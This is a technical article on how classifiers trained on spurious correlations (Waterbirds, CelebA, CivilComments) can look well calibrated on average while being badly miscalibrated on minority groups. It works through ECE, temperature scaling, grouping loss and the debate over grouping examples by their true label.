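# Average and worst-group calibration of classifiers trained on spurious correlations

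## Spurious correlations, groups and calibration

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a label and a probability for that label. Suppose a classifier has learned to tell waterbirds (gulls, puffins, mallards) from landbirds using photographs in which waterbirds nearly always appear over water and landbirds over land. Given a photograph of a gull in front of a bamboo forest, it may return the wrong label, "landbird", with a probability of 98%, which gives a user no reason to doubt the label.

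The 98% figure comes from Waterbirds, the benchmark behind this example, where 98.4% of the training photographs with a land background show a landbird. If a classifier relied only on the background, 98.4% would be the right probability of a landbird to output across all land photographs, but it would be very wrong for the ones that show waterbirds.

A spurious attribute is a feature that correlates with the label in training but does not determine it. When the label is bird type (waterbird or landbird) and the attribute is background (water or land), combining them gives four label-and-attribute groups. The two that break the training correlation, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, are called the minority groups. An attribute group is coarser and contains every photograph with a given background, whatever the bird. Calibration figures for attribute groups can differ considerably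 from those for label-and-attribute groups.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, used Bayes' rule to show where the attribute enters. They split the input x into core features (the bird) and an attribute a (the background), so that the probability of a label y becomes a product of three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{core} \mid y)}{P(x_{core})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{core})}{P(a \mid x_{core})} \cdot P(y)$$

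The middle factor represents the spurious correlation. In the Waterbirds training set, about 95% of landbirds but only 5% of waterbirds have a land background, so a land background multiplies the odds of "landbird" by roughly 19, whatever the bird looks like. A classifier that has learned this ratio will keep applying it to photographs where it no longer holds.

### Confidence and calibration

A neural classifier computes one raw score, called a logit, for each label. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum, which yields probabilities that add up to one. With two labels, only the difference between the logits matters. If the gull photograph gets 3.1 for "landbird" and −1.0 for "waterbird", the probability of "landbird" is 1/(1 + e^−4.1), or 0.984. Confidence is the probability of the predicted label, which is at least 0.5 in a two-label task.

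*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a classifier as perfectly calibrated when, for every confidence level p, a fraction p of the predictions made with that confidence are correct. For example, of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Because a single prediction is either right or wrong, calibration is defined over a set of examples, and the same classifier can be well calibrated on one set and poorly calibrated on another.

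The usual picture of calibration is the reliability diagram. It sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence and plots the accuracy of each bin against its confidence. A calibrated classifier lies on the diagonal, an overconfident one below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With n examples in M bins, where acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence of bin B_m,

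$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

An invented example with 100 photographs and three bins:

| Confidence bin | Photographs | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.96 | 46 | 0.92 | 0.04 |

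The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.06, which papers usually report as 6%. The confidence gap is a simpler measure, defined as mean confidence minus accuracy over the whole set. Here it is 0.84 − 0.80 = +0.04, and a positive value means overconfidence. The gap is smaller than the ECE because the lowest bin is underconfident, which offsets part of the overconfidence in the other two. The absolute value of the gap never exceeds the ECE, and the two are equal when there is only one bin.

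*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) lists the known weaknesses of ECE at length. A classifier can have a low ECE without being useful. For example, 77% of the Waterbirds training photographs show landbirds, so a program that always answered "landbird" with 77% confidence would have an ECE of almost zero on them. The estimate is also noisy when bins contain few examples. Its dependence on sample size is a bigger problem for comparing groups. If a classifier's calibration stays fixed, its measured ECE falls as the number of examples grows, so a group of 180 photographs will tend to show a larger error than a set of 20,000 only because it is smaller.

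Papers also differ in which probability they calibrate. Some use the probability of the predicted label, as above, which Lane describes as the most common form for tasks with many labels. Others use the probability of a fixed positive class, such as "waterbird", and compare it with how often that class occurs. This is customary in two-label tasks. The choice can change the result. For example, if a classifier gives 100 photographs a waterbird probability of 0.9 and 80 of them show waterbirds, and gives another 100 a probability of 0.1 and none of them do, then both bins are off by 0.10 under the positive-class convention, and the ECE is 0.10. Under the predicted-label convention, all 200 photographs have confidence 0.9 and 180 of the predictions are correct, so the ECE is zero. Below, confidence and ECE refer to the predicted label unless we note that a study uses the positive class.

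### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the standard fix for miscalibration, and *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) describes it as arguably the most common method. It divides all logits by a positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax. Setting T above 1 lowers confidence by moving the probabilities closer together, while setting it below 1 raises confidence. Guo and colleagues choose T on held-out validation data by minimising the negative log-likelihood, a loss that penalises low probability on the true label.

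For the gull photograph, T = 2 halves the difference between the logits from 4.1 to 2.05, and the confidence drops from 98% to 89%. At T = 4 it is 74%. The prediction remains "landbird" at every temperature because dividing by a positive number preserves the order of the logits, so accuracy does not change. The same T applies to every photograph, correct or not, so a minority group gets the same scaling as the rest.

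For this method, Guo and colleagues assume that training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. The usual Waterbirds splits do not satisfy this assumption.

### The three benchmarks

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made Waterbirds by combining two photograph collections. They cropped birds from Caltech-UCSD Birds, using that collection's outline masks, and pasted them onto scenes from Places. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird" and all other birds "landbird". The water backgrounds show an ocean or natural lake, and the land backgrounds show a bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of each class has the matching background and 5% has the other one.

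CelebA is an existing collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs with attribute tags. The task is to predict whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender, as tagged in the dataset.

| Group | Training | Share of training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds: landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds: waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
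| Waterbirds: waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
| CelebA: non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 |
| CelebA: non-blond man | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 |
| CelebA: blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 |
| CelebA: blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 |

These counts agree with those in *Mind the GAP* (2024), and the training columns add up to the 4,795 and 162,770 examples that Sagawa and colleagues state. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) uses the same training groups. Other papers report different counts. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) uses a Waterbirds training set of 3,486, 184, 56 and 1,069 photographs, and *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) lists a CelebA training set with only 1,102 blond men.

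In CelebA, gender predicts hair color much better for men than for women. In the training set, 98% of the men are not blond, compared with three quarters of the women. Blond men are therefore the only group that is an exception to a strong pattern, and the test set has just 180 of them.

CivilComments consists of online comments labeled by whether they are toxic, meaning roughly rude or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a conversation. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, released nearly two million comments, 450,000 of them annotated with the identities they mention, such as Muslim, Black or female. They were concerned that toxicity classifiers learn to associate the names of frequently attacked groups with toxicity, and so give high toxicity scores to harmless comments that mention those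 groups.

Later papers divided these comments into groups in incompatible ways. The best-known grouping comes from *WILDS* (2020), a suite of datasets for testing models under changed conditions. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) explains that WILDS splits the comments mentioning each of eight identities into toxic and non-toxic, which makes 16 groups. The groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities, and a comment that mentions none belongs to no group. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) used a single attribute, whether the comment mentions Christianity, and so had four groups. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) also trained with four groups, but based them on mentions of "Black".

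*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) uses only one attribute, whether a comment mentions any identity. Of its 269,038 training comments, 148,186 non-toxic and 12,731 toxic ones mention no identity, while 90,337 non-toxic and 17,784 toxic ones mention at least one. Among the comments that mention an identity, 16.4% are toxic, against 7.9% of the others, a much weaker correlation than in the image benchmarks. Yang and colleagues used a smaller version with 148,304 training comments and eight attributes.

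The worst group on CivilComments in one paper can therefore be toxic comments that mention no identity, a group that another paper does not define. Worst-group figures from two studies are directly comparable only if the groups match, even when both studies report the same metric for the same kind of network.

### Standard training and group DRO

Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all training examples. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set, so they have little weight in that average. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, shows the effect. When Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, with ERM, its average accuracy on Waterbirds was 97.3% but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the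 loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. It requires a group label for every training example, but the trained classifier receives no group information at test time.

### Two meanings of "average"

Fifty-six waterbirds on land may be enough to train with, but a test set with equally few would give very unsteady estimates. Sagawa and colleagues therefore balanced the backgrounds within each class when they built the validation and test sets. Half of the 4,510 test landbirds have a land background and half a water background, and likewise for the 1,284 waterbirds. (*The Group Robustness is in the Details* prints 2,225 for each landbird group, but only 2,255 gives the full test set of 5,794.)

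The average over this test set then depends on how the groups are weighted. A classifier might be right on 99% of landbirds on land, 80% of landbirds on water, 60% of waterbirds on land and 95% of waterbirds on water. Its average accuracy is 86.8% if every test photograph counts equally, and 96.9% if the four groups are weighted by their shares of the training set. Sagawa and colleagues report averages weighted by training shares, including their 97.3%. The two averages are nearly equal on CelebA, because its groups have nearly the same shares in the test set as in the training set.

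The same ambiguity affects calibration, and it is harder to resolve for ECE than for accuracy. A reader can compute either average accuracy from the four group accuracies, but not the overall ECE from the four group ECEs, because overconfidence in one group can cancel underconfidence in another within the same bin. Computing ECE at training proportions from the balanced test set requires reweighting the individual photographs before binning, with a weight of 1.87 for each landbird on land and about 0.1 for each waterbird on land.

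Temperature scaling has the same problem because the temperature is fitted on a validation set. Le and colleagues point out that tuning on the balanced Waterbirds validation set uses information about the test distribution. This applies to fitting a temperature too. The version of Waterbirds in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* instead has a skewed validation set, with 13 waterbirds on land among 1,199 photographs, so a temperature fitted there is fitted to a different mixture of groups. The two mixtures differ greatly. Landbirds appear in 98.4% of the standard training photographs with a land background, compared with 77.8% of those in the test set.

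## How a small average error hides a large group error

### Small groups carry little weight

Suppose that the examples fall into groups that do not overlap, and that group g holds a share w_g of them. For group g and confidence bin m, let d_{g,m} be the sum of confidence minus correctness (1 for a correct prediction, 0 for a wrong one) over the group's examples in that bin, divided by the size of the whole group. The group's ECE is then the sum of |d_{g,m}| over all bins. In the pooled ECE, the groups add up inside each bin before the absolute value applies:

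$$\mathrm{ECE}_{pool} = \sum_m \Bigl|\sum_g w_g\, d_{g,m}\Bigr| \;\le\; \sum_g w_g \sum_m |d_{g,m}| = \sum_g w_g\, \mathrm{ECE}_g$$

The average ECE is at most the sum of the group ECEs, each weighted by the group's share of the data, as long as every group uses the same bins. This bound does not directly apply to overlapping groups like those in WILDS, where one comment can be counted in several groups.

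Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set. In a pool with those proportions, a classifier's overconfidence of 50 points in every bin for this group would add at most 0.012 × 50 = 0.6 points to the average ECE, which is easy to overlook. The group makes up 11.1% of the balanced test set, where the same gap could add 5.5 points.

### Errors of opposite sign cancel

A small average calibration error does not guarantee a small error in every group, because overconfidence in one group can offset underconfidence in another within a bin. Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023) call this the cancellation effect in *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*. In their example, a classifier gives every input a confidence of 0.7. Half of the inputs come from a group with accuracy 0.5 and half from a group with accuracy 0.9. The pooled accuracy is 0.7, so the ECE is zero,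 although confidence differs from accuracy by 20 percentage points in each group.

A classifier that relies only on the background and predicts "landbird" with 98.4% confidence for every land photograph in the Waterbirds training set has an ECE of zero over those photographs. But it gets every waterbird among them wrong, so its confidence on that group exceeds its accuracy by 98.4 points.

A small error on the rest of the data can offset a large error on a rare group. If a classifier is overconfident by 50 points on a group that makes up 1.2% of the data, underconfidence of only 0.6 points on the rest cancels the gap in the average. An error of that size is too small to notice in a reliability diagram.

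### A worked example

Suppose 95% of examples belong to a majority group with accuracy 0.99 and 5% to a minority group with accuracy 0.50. Every example has a logit margin of 4, meaning the logit of the predicted label exceeds the other by 4. The confidence is therefore 1/(1 + e^−4) = 0.982 for every example, so all examples fall in one bin.

The pooled accuracy is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.9655. Before any correction, the ECE is 0.982 − 0.9655, or about 1.7 points. Temperature scaling can remove all of it by lowering the confidence to 0.9655. This corresponds to a margin of ln(0.9655/0.0345) = 3.33, so the fitted temperature is 4/3.33 = 1.20.

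After this correction the pooled ECE is exactly zero. The minority is still overconfident by 46.6 points, down from 48.2, and the majority's underconfidence has grown from 0.8 points to 2.5. Weighted by group size, the unrounded gaps are 0.05 × 46.55 and 0.95 × 2.45, both 2.33 points, so they cancel in the pooled average.

The share-weighted sum of the group errors actually rises, from 3.2 to 4.7 points. By that measure the correction has made the classifier worse, even though the standard metric now shows perfect calibration. Other temperatures trade one group against the other:

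| Temperature | Confidence | Majority gap | Minority gap | Pooled ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 | −0.8 | +48.2 | 1.7 |
| 1.20 | 0.9655 | −2.5 | +46.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.881 | −10.9 | +38.1 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 0.731 | −25.9 | +23.1 | 23.4 |
| 10 | 0.599 | −39.1 | +9.9 | 36.7 |
| no limit | 0.500 | −49.0 | 0 | 46.6 |

(Gaps and ECE are in percentage points.) The minority-group gap closes only when the classifier's confidence is 50% on every prediction, including those that are correct 99% of the time.

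### The condition that determines the temperature

The example is simple because all margins are equal. In general, let s be the margin of an example, which is never negative, and let c be 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Write σ(x) for 1/(1 + e^−x). At temperature T the classifier gives the predicted label a probability of σ(s/T), so the true label gets σ(s/T) if c = 1 and 1 − σ(s/T) if c = 0. With β = 1/T, the negative log-likelihood over n validation examples is

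$$L(\beta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Bigl[c_i \log \sigma(\beta s_i) + (1-c_i)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(\beta s_i)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The derivative of log σ(βs) with respect to β is s(1 − σ(βs)), and that of log(1 − σ(βs)) is −sσ(βs). Substituting both and setting the total to zero gives the condition for the fitted temperature:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i\bigl(\sigma(s_i/T) - c_i\bigr) = 0$$

Each term is the example's confidence minus its correctness, multiplied by its margin. Sorting the examples by group turns the condition into

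$$\sum_g w_g \cdot \mathrm{mean}_g\bigl[s\,(\sigma(s/T) - c)\bigr] = 0$$

Each group thus counts by its share of the validation set. Nothing in the condition requires any single group's term to be zero.

In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that, for any number of classes, the loss L is convex in β and has a single minimum when the validation set contains at least one error. For two classes, a finite best temperature also requires correct predictions to account for more than half of the total margin. Otherwise the loss keeps falling as T grows, and the best confidence is 0.5 for every prediction. With no errors, the best temperature is zero, which pushes every confidence to 100%. This can happen when the validation set is very small, and Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping T at 1 or above as one safeguard.

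The fitted temperature depends on the mixture of groups in the validation set. If the minority made up half of that set, the same classifier would have a pooled accuracy of 0.745 and a fitted temperature of 3.73. The pooled ECE would again be zero, but the group gaps would be +24.5 and −24.5 points. With this temperature, the classifier would be 22 points underconfident on average on the 95/5 mixture.

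The groups' margins also affect the fitted temperature. If the majority has a margin of 5 and the minority a margin of 2, with the same accuracies and 95/5 split, the minority holds 2% of the total margin and has less influence on the temperature than its 5% share suggests. The fitted temperature is then 1.23, the minority's gap is 33.5 points, and the pooled mean confidence stays one point above the accuracy. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) proposes a different rule, which drops the factor s and picks the temperature at which mean confidence equals accuracy. Here that temperature is 1.38, which removes the one-point excess but only reduces the minority's gap to 30.9 points, because this rule also constrains a single average over the pool.

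### A floor below 50% accuracy

For groups that the classifier gets wrong more often than right, there is a limit that no temperature can overcome. The margin s is never negative and T is positive, so σ(s/T) is at least σ(0) = 0.5 for every example. The mean confidence of any group is then at least 0.5 as well. The group's accuracy A does not change with T, so

$$\text{confidence gap} = \text{mean confidence} - A \;\ge\; 0.5 - A$$

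With two labels, a group whose accuracy A is below 0.5 remains overconfident by at least 0.5 − A at every temperature. Its ECE is also at least 0.5 − A, because ECE is never smaller than the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy. A group with 30% accuracy therefore has an ECE of at least 20 percentage points, even with a temperature fitted to that group alone. Guo and colleagues note that with K labels, confidence approaches 1/K as the temperature grows, so the corresponding lower bound is 1/K − A.

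Temperature scaling can match a group's confidence to its accuracy when that accuracy is above 50%, but it can make other groups underconfident. Sagawa and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% on Waterbirds. If all margins were 4, a temperature of about 9.9 would bring that group's confidence down to its accuracy. A group with 99% accuracy would then also have 60% confidence, making it 39 points underconfident.

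### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Temperature scaling has only one parameter. Two older methods, both common for two-label tasks, are more flexible. Platt scaling replaces the logit z of the positive class with az + b and fits a and b on held-out data. Temperature scaling is the special case a = 1/T and b = 0. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases and whose number of steps depends on the data, so it can follow almost any reliability diagram.

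Both methods still compute the new probability from the old score and nothing else. If two photographs have the same score, they get the same new probability, whatever they show. In the worked example, a method that keeps the predicted labels and gives every example the same confidence q is off by |q − 0.99| on the majority and |q − 0.50| on the minority. The larger of these is at least 24.5 points, half the difference between the two accuracies, for any choice of q. (Platt scaling and isotonic regression can treat the two predicted labels differently, and they can change a label. Among photographs with the same score they are as limited as temperature scaling.)

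Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give a name to the error that remains. They split the expected loss of a classifier into three parts. For the squared error of a confidence S, with C the average accuracy at that confidence and Q the true probability of being correct on the particular input, these are

$$\mathbb{E}[(S-C)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(C-Q)^2] + \mathbb{E}[Q(1-Q)]$$

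The first is the calibration loss. The second is the grouping loss, which arises when inputs with the same score differ in their true probabilities. The third is irreducible because it comes from randomness in the labels. In the worked example, if the probability of a correct prediction depends only on the group, the calibration loss is 0.0003 before temperature scaling removes it, the grouping loss is 0.0114, and the irreducible part is 0.0219.

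Perez-Lebel and colleagues also prove that recalibrating the score never reduces the grouping loss. An invertible map such as temperature scaling leaves it unchanged, and a map that merges different scores can increase it. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, reach the same conclusion for every proper loss, meaning a loss whose expected value is lowest when the reported probabilities are the true ones. They argue that reducing the grouping loss requires a score that retains more information about the input.

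How much this matters depends on how much the groups' scores overlap. In the variant where the majority has a margin of 5 and the minority a margin of 2, isotonic regression could map the first score to 0.99 and the second to 0.50, which would eliminate both gaps. The remaining error comes from minority examples that the classifier scores as high as the majority. This error also matters most for abstention, since low confidence does not flag these examples.

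### Examples with real data

Kelly and Smyth (2022), in *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*, trained a neural network to detect cardiovascular disease from 49,000 patient records and then applied Platt scaling. On 15,000 test records, its ECE was 0.74%, and its reliability diagram lay almost on the diagonal. But plotting error against age showed that the network was underconfident by more than five points for younger patients and clearly overconfident for older ones. To summarise these errors, they sorted patients into bins by age instead of confidence and averaged the absolute gap between accuracy and mean confidence over the bins. This average was 2.04%, nearly three times the ECE. It may still understate the problem, because errors at different confidence levels can cancel within an age bin.

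Their second case, a network that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000, shows how recalibration brings the cancellation about:

| Correction | ECE | Error by age |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.67% | 20.67% |
| Platt scaling | 4.57% | 10.13% |
| Scaling-binning | 2.27% | 9.25% |
| Beta calibration | 1.65% | 9.59% |
| Separate corrections by age | 1.64% | 2.11% |

Without correction, the network was overconfident at every age and every confidence level. Kelly and Smyth prove that the ECE and the error by age must be equal in that case, because there is no underconfidence to offset the overconfidence. The score-only methods, which also include scaling-binning and beta calibration, then lowered confidence by a similar amount at all ages. This left the network overconfident for people between 35 and 65, who were the hardest to classify, and made it underconfident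 for everyone else. These opposite errors partly cancelled in the ECE, which fell by as much as 92%, while the error by age fell by only about half.

The group error is not large for every variable. For a language model that rated Yelp reviews as positive or negative, beta calibration cut the calibration error measured by review length from 1.93% to 0.37%. Perez-Lebel and colleagues likewise found no substantial grouping loss on the ordinary ImageNet validation set, but they found strong grouping loss on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of familiar objects, and it remained high after isotonic regression.

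*Beyond Probability Partitions* (Yang, Zhan and Gan) merges the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small images, into two labels of five classes each. It then fits isotonic regression on the test labels themselves, which gives the method an unfair advantage. Overall calibration was nearly perfect, but the network was clearly underconfident on six of the original classes taken together and overconfident on the other four. The experiment was built as an illustration, so it shows that the effect can occur in a real network, but not how common it is. None of these cases involves a deliberately planted spurious attribute. On CivilComments, *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) fitted a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged for every group.

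### Corrections that use more than the score

The row for separate corrections by age suggests that giving the correction some information about the input may reduce the group error. *Towards Fair and Calibrated Models* (2023) fits one temperature per sensitive group. In the worked example, a temperature of 0.87 would bring the majority to 0.99, and raising the minority's temperature would bring it towards 0.50. However, this method requires the group of each new example to be known. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) instead divides the input space into regions and recalibrates within each. It proves that this cannot increase the grouping loss, and that the reduction depends on how much the corrected probabilities differ between regions at the same original score. Recalibrating by region would therefore help little if the regions did not separate the groups.

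Small groups also make it hard to fit a separate correction for each group. In *Beyond Confidence*, Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023) classified skin conditions in clinical photographs and fitted a separate temperature for each range of skin tones, but the results were almost the same as with a single temperature. They suspect that some groups had too few calibration images; the smallest had 131. A correction based on how unusual each photograph was, which needed no group labels, did better.

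### Why training produces large margins

Recalibration would have little to correct if the classifier gave minority examples small margins, but it often does not because of how the training loss weights examples. For a single example, the derivative of the log loss with respect to the logit difference equals, in magnitude, the probability assigned to the wrong label. This derivative scales the example's contribution to the weight gradient, and it is near 1 when the classifier is badly wrong and near 0 when it is confidently right.

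Suppose a classifier sets one shared term for all land photographs in Waterbirds, and let p be the resulting probability of "landbird". Each of the 3,498 landbirds pulls the term up with force 1 − p, and each of the 56 waterbirds pulls it down with force p. The total forces balance at p = 0.984, where each is about 55. The resulting margin of 4.1 comes from the training proportions alone, so a strong shortcut can produce very confident errors on the minority without any overfitting.

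Memorisation makes the imbalance worse. A large network can also learn details specific to the 56 waterbird photographs, such as the outline of one gull or the pattern of one bamboo stem, and use them to label those photographs correctly. Once it gives each one a 2% probability of "landbird", their combined pull on the shared background term drops from 55 to about 1. The landbirds keep pushing the term up until their own combined pull is just as small. A new photograph of a waterbird on land lacks the memorised details, but the enlarged background term still applies. Real networks also learn a good deal about the birds themselves, so this simplified account of one mechanism does not predict the size of the error.

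Experiments support parts of this explanation. Guo and colleagues observed that after a network classifies almost all training examples correctly, it can still lower its loss by raising its confidence. In one of their runs on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, the test loss got worse late in training while the test error fell from 29% to 27%, and the best temperature rose throughout. Xiong and colleagues found that accuracy was 31.67 points higher on training images than on validation images in sparse regions of the data, but only 0.6 points higher in dense regions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that, at the same confidence level, models were more overconfident on rarer inputs, which needed higher temperatures. They also proved a version of this for logistic regression on Gaussian data, where the effect grows as the training set shrinks.

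These experiments concern rare inputs in general, but a minority group under a spurious correlation may not lie in a sparse region of the network's feature space. Xiong and colleagues measure sparseness by distances between the network's internal features. If those features mostly encode the background, an image of a gull in front of bamboo lies close to thousands of landbird images, and a method that lowers confidence in sparse regions could leave the network's confidence on the gull at 98%.

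## Groups defined with and without the true label

A Waterbirds classifier that relies only on the background can be perfectly calibrated on land photographs and still be overconfident by 98 percentage points on the waterbirds among them. The land photographs form an attribute group, and the waterbirds among them form a label-and-attribute group because they are also selected by their true label. Whether the overconfidence on the second group is a calibration failure is debatable, because grouping examples by true label can make even a sensible predictor look badly miscalibrated.

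### A predictor that uses only gender

The CelebA training set contains 68,261 men, of whom 1,387 are blond. A predictor given only the gender tag can do no better than assign every man a 2.0% probability of being blond, so it predicts "not blond" with 98.0% confidence. Of the 94,509 women, 22,880 are blond, so it predicts "not blond" for women with 75.8% confidence.

| Training examples | Confidence | Accuracy | Confidence gap |
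|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 98.0% | 98.0% | 0 |
| Non-blond men | 98.0% | 100% | −2.0 |
| Blond men | 98.0% | 0% | +98.0 |
| All women | 75.8% | 75.8% | 0 |
| Non-blond women | 75.8% | 100% | −24.2 |
| Blond women | 75.8% | 0% | +75.8 |

The worst-group calibration error is zero over the two attribute groups and 98.0 points over the four label-and-attribute groups. The attribute groups are also close to calibrated on the test set, with errors of 0.3 points for men and 4.0 points for women.

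The predictor gives every man the same answer and is wrong on exactly the blond ones, so selecting the blond men selects its errors. Grouping by the true label separates errors from correct predictions in the same way for any calibrated predictor that is less than certain. Among the examples for which it predicts a particular label with confidence c, a fraction c have that label. Accuracy on these is 100%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is c − 1. Accuracy on the rest is zero, so the gap is c, which is at least 50 points in a two-label task. The two gaps cancel when averaged in proportion to group size.

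Under the positive-class convention, the calibration error of a group defined by label and attribute barely measures calibration. In the group of blond men, for example, everyone is blond, so the rate of the positive class is 100% in every bin. The ECE is then one minus the mean probability given to "blond", and it is zero only if the classifier gives "blond" a probability of 1 on every example in the group.

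### The objection from forecasting

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives a general statistical argument against judging forecasts this way. It points out that public debate tends to judge forecasts only after a disaster, which discredits good forecasters and makes always predicting disaster a winning strategy.

Lerch and colleagues show this in a simulation. Each observation comes from a normal distribution with variance 2/3 around a mean that itself varies. One forecaster knows the mean and reports it, while an "extremist" always adds 2.5 to it. Over all observations, the mean squared error is 0.67 for the first forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. Over the largest 5% of observations, it is 2.12 for the first forecaster and 1.61 for the extremist. They conclude that sorting by the forecast is sound but sorting by the outcome should be avoided. Binning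 examples by confidence, as ECE does, sorts them by the forecast, but dividing them into label-and-attribute groups first sorts them by the outcome.

The same perverse incentive arises with the gender-only predictor. If it reported 50% for everyone, its worst error over the four label-and-attribute groups would fall from 98 points to 50, even though it would become underconfident by 48 points on men and gain no information about hair colour. On this view, the overconfidence on blond men is an artefact of how the group was chosen.

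### The reply: the photograph shows the hair

The objection is strongest when the outcome is hard to predict. In the simulation, the extremist stops winning once the known mean determines most of the observation, and Lerch and colleagues tie the dilemma to settings with weak predictability. Hair color in a photograph is usually easy to predict. A classifier that used the whole photograph would be confident and right on most blond men and would have small gaps on all four groups. The 98-point gap therefore measures information in the input that the predictor did not use.

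The grouping loss of Perez-Lebel and colleagues measures how much the true probability varies among examples with the same score. The predictor gives every man in CelebA a score of 0.0203 for "blond". If the photograph determines whether a man is blond, the true probability is 1 for each blond man and 0 for every other man. The grouping loss for squared error is then 0.0203 × 0.9797 = 0.0199, and the calibration and irreducible losses are both zero. If the input contained only the gender tag, the true probability would be 0.0203 for every man, so the grouping loss would be zero and the irreducible loss would be 0.0199.

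The scores, the labels and every gap in the table are the same in both cases, so the gap on blond men does not show that the predictor ignored anything unless we also assume that the photograph shows the hair. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado make the general point that calibration is relative to the information a predictor retains. They prove that the grouping loss is zero only if the score preserves all the information in the input about the label. Under log loss, the grouping loss equals the mutual information between label and input given the score. For the gender-only predictor, this is 0.14 bits per photograph of a man, provided that the photograph determines the hair color.

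The true probabilities are unknown for a real network, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues use a decision tree on the network's internal features to divide the examples in each score bin into regions, then compare the outcome rates between regions on separate data. This misses differences inside a region, so it gives a lower bound on the grouping loss. Splitting each bin by the true label gives an upper bound, because it counts all the randomness in the labels as if it were ignored information. Using the decision-tree method, Perez-Lebel and colleagues found grouping loss in a language model when it assigned questions to topics it had not been trained on, but no evidence of it on topics it had seen.

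Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, also distinguish the two cases. Their separation gap is the average difference between the mean score of a label-and-attribute group and the mean score of everyone with the same label. For the best possible predictor, which knows the features X and the attribute A, they prove that

$$\text{separation gap} \;\ge\; \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Var}[Y \mid X, A]}{\mathrm{Var}[Y]} \cdot \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\Pr[Y=1] - \Pr[Y=1 \mid A]\bigr|$$

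The fraction is the share of the label's variance that the input leaves unexplained, and the other factor is the average difference between a group's rate of blond hair and the overall rate. In CelebA, with gender as the only input, the two factors are 0.906 and 0.108, so even the best predictor has a separation gap of at least 9.8 points. If the photograph determines the label, the fraction and the best predictor's gap are both zero.

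### How well the input determines the label

Hair color is not always clear from a photograph. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently label 1,000 CelebA images, and the two disagreed about blond hair on 101 of them. The labelers worked from cropped faces, which may have made the task harder. CelebA's own labels are also inconsistent. In 112 of 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces, one copy is tagged blond and the other is not.

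A small amount of ambiguity can matter a great deal for a rare group. Let Q be the true probability that a man in a photograph has the tag "blond", and suppose a classifier reports exactly Q. Its mean probability for "blond" on the men with that tag is E[Q²]/E[Q], which falls short of 1 by

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[Q^2]}{\mathbb{E}[Q]} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Q(1-Q)]}{\mathbb{E}[Q]}$$

This shortfall is the group's ECE under the positive-class convention. It equals the average label noise among men divided by the fraction of men who are blond (2.0%), which multiplies the noise by about 49.

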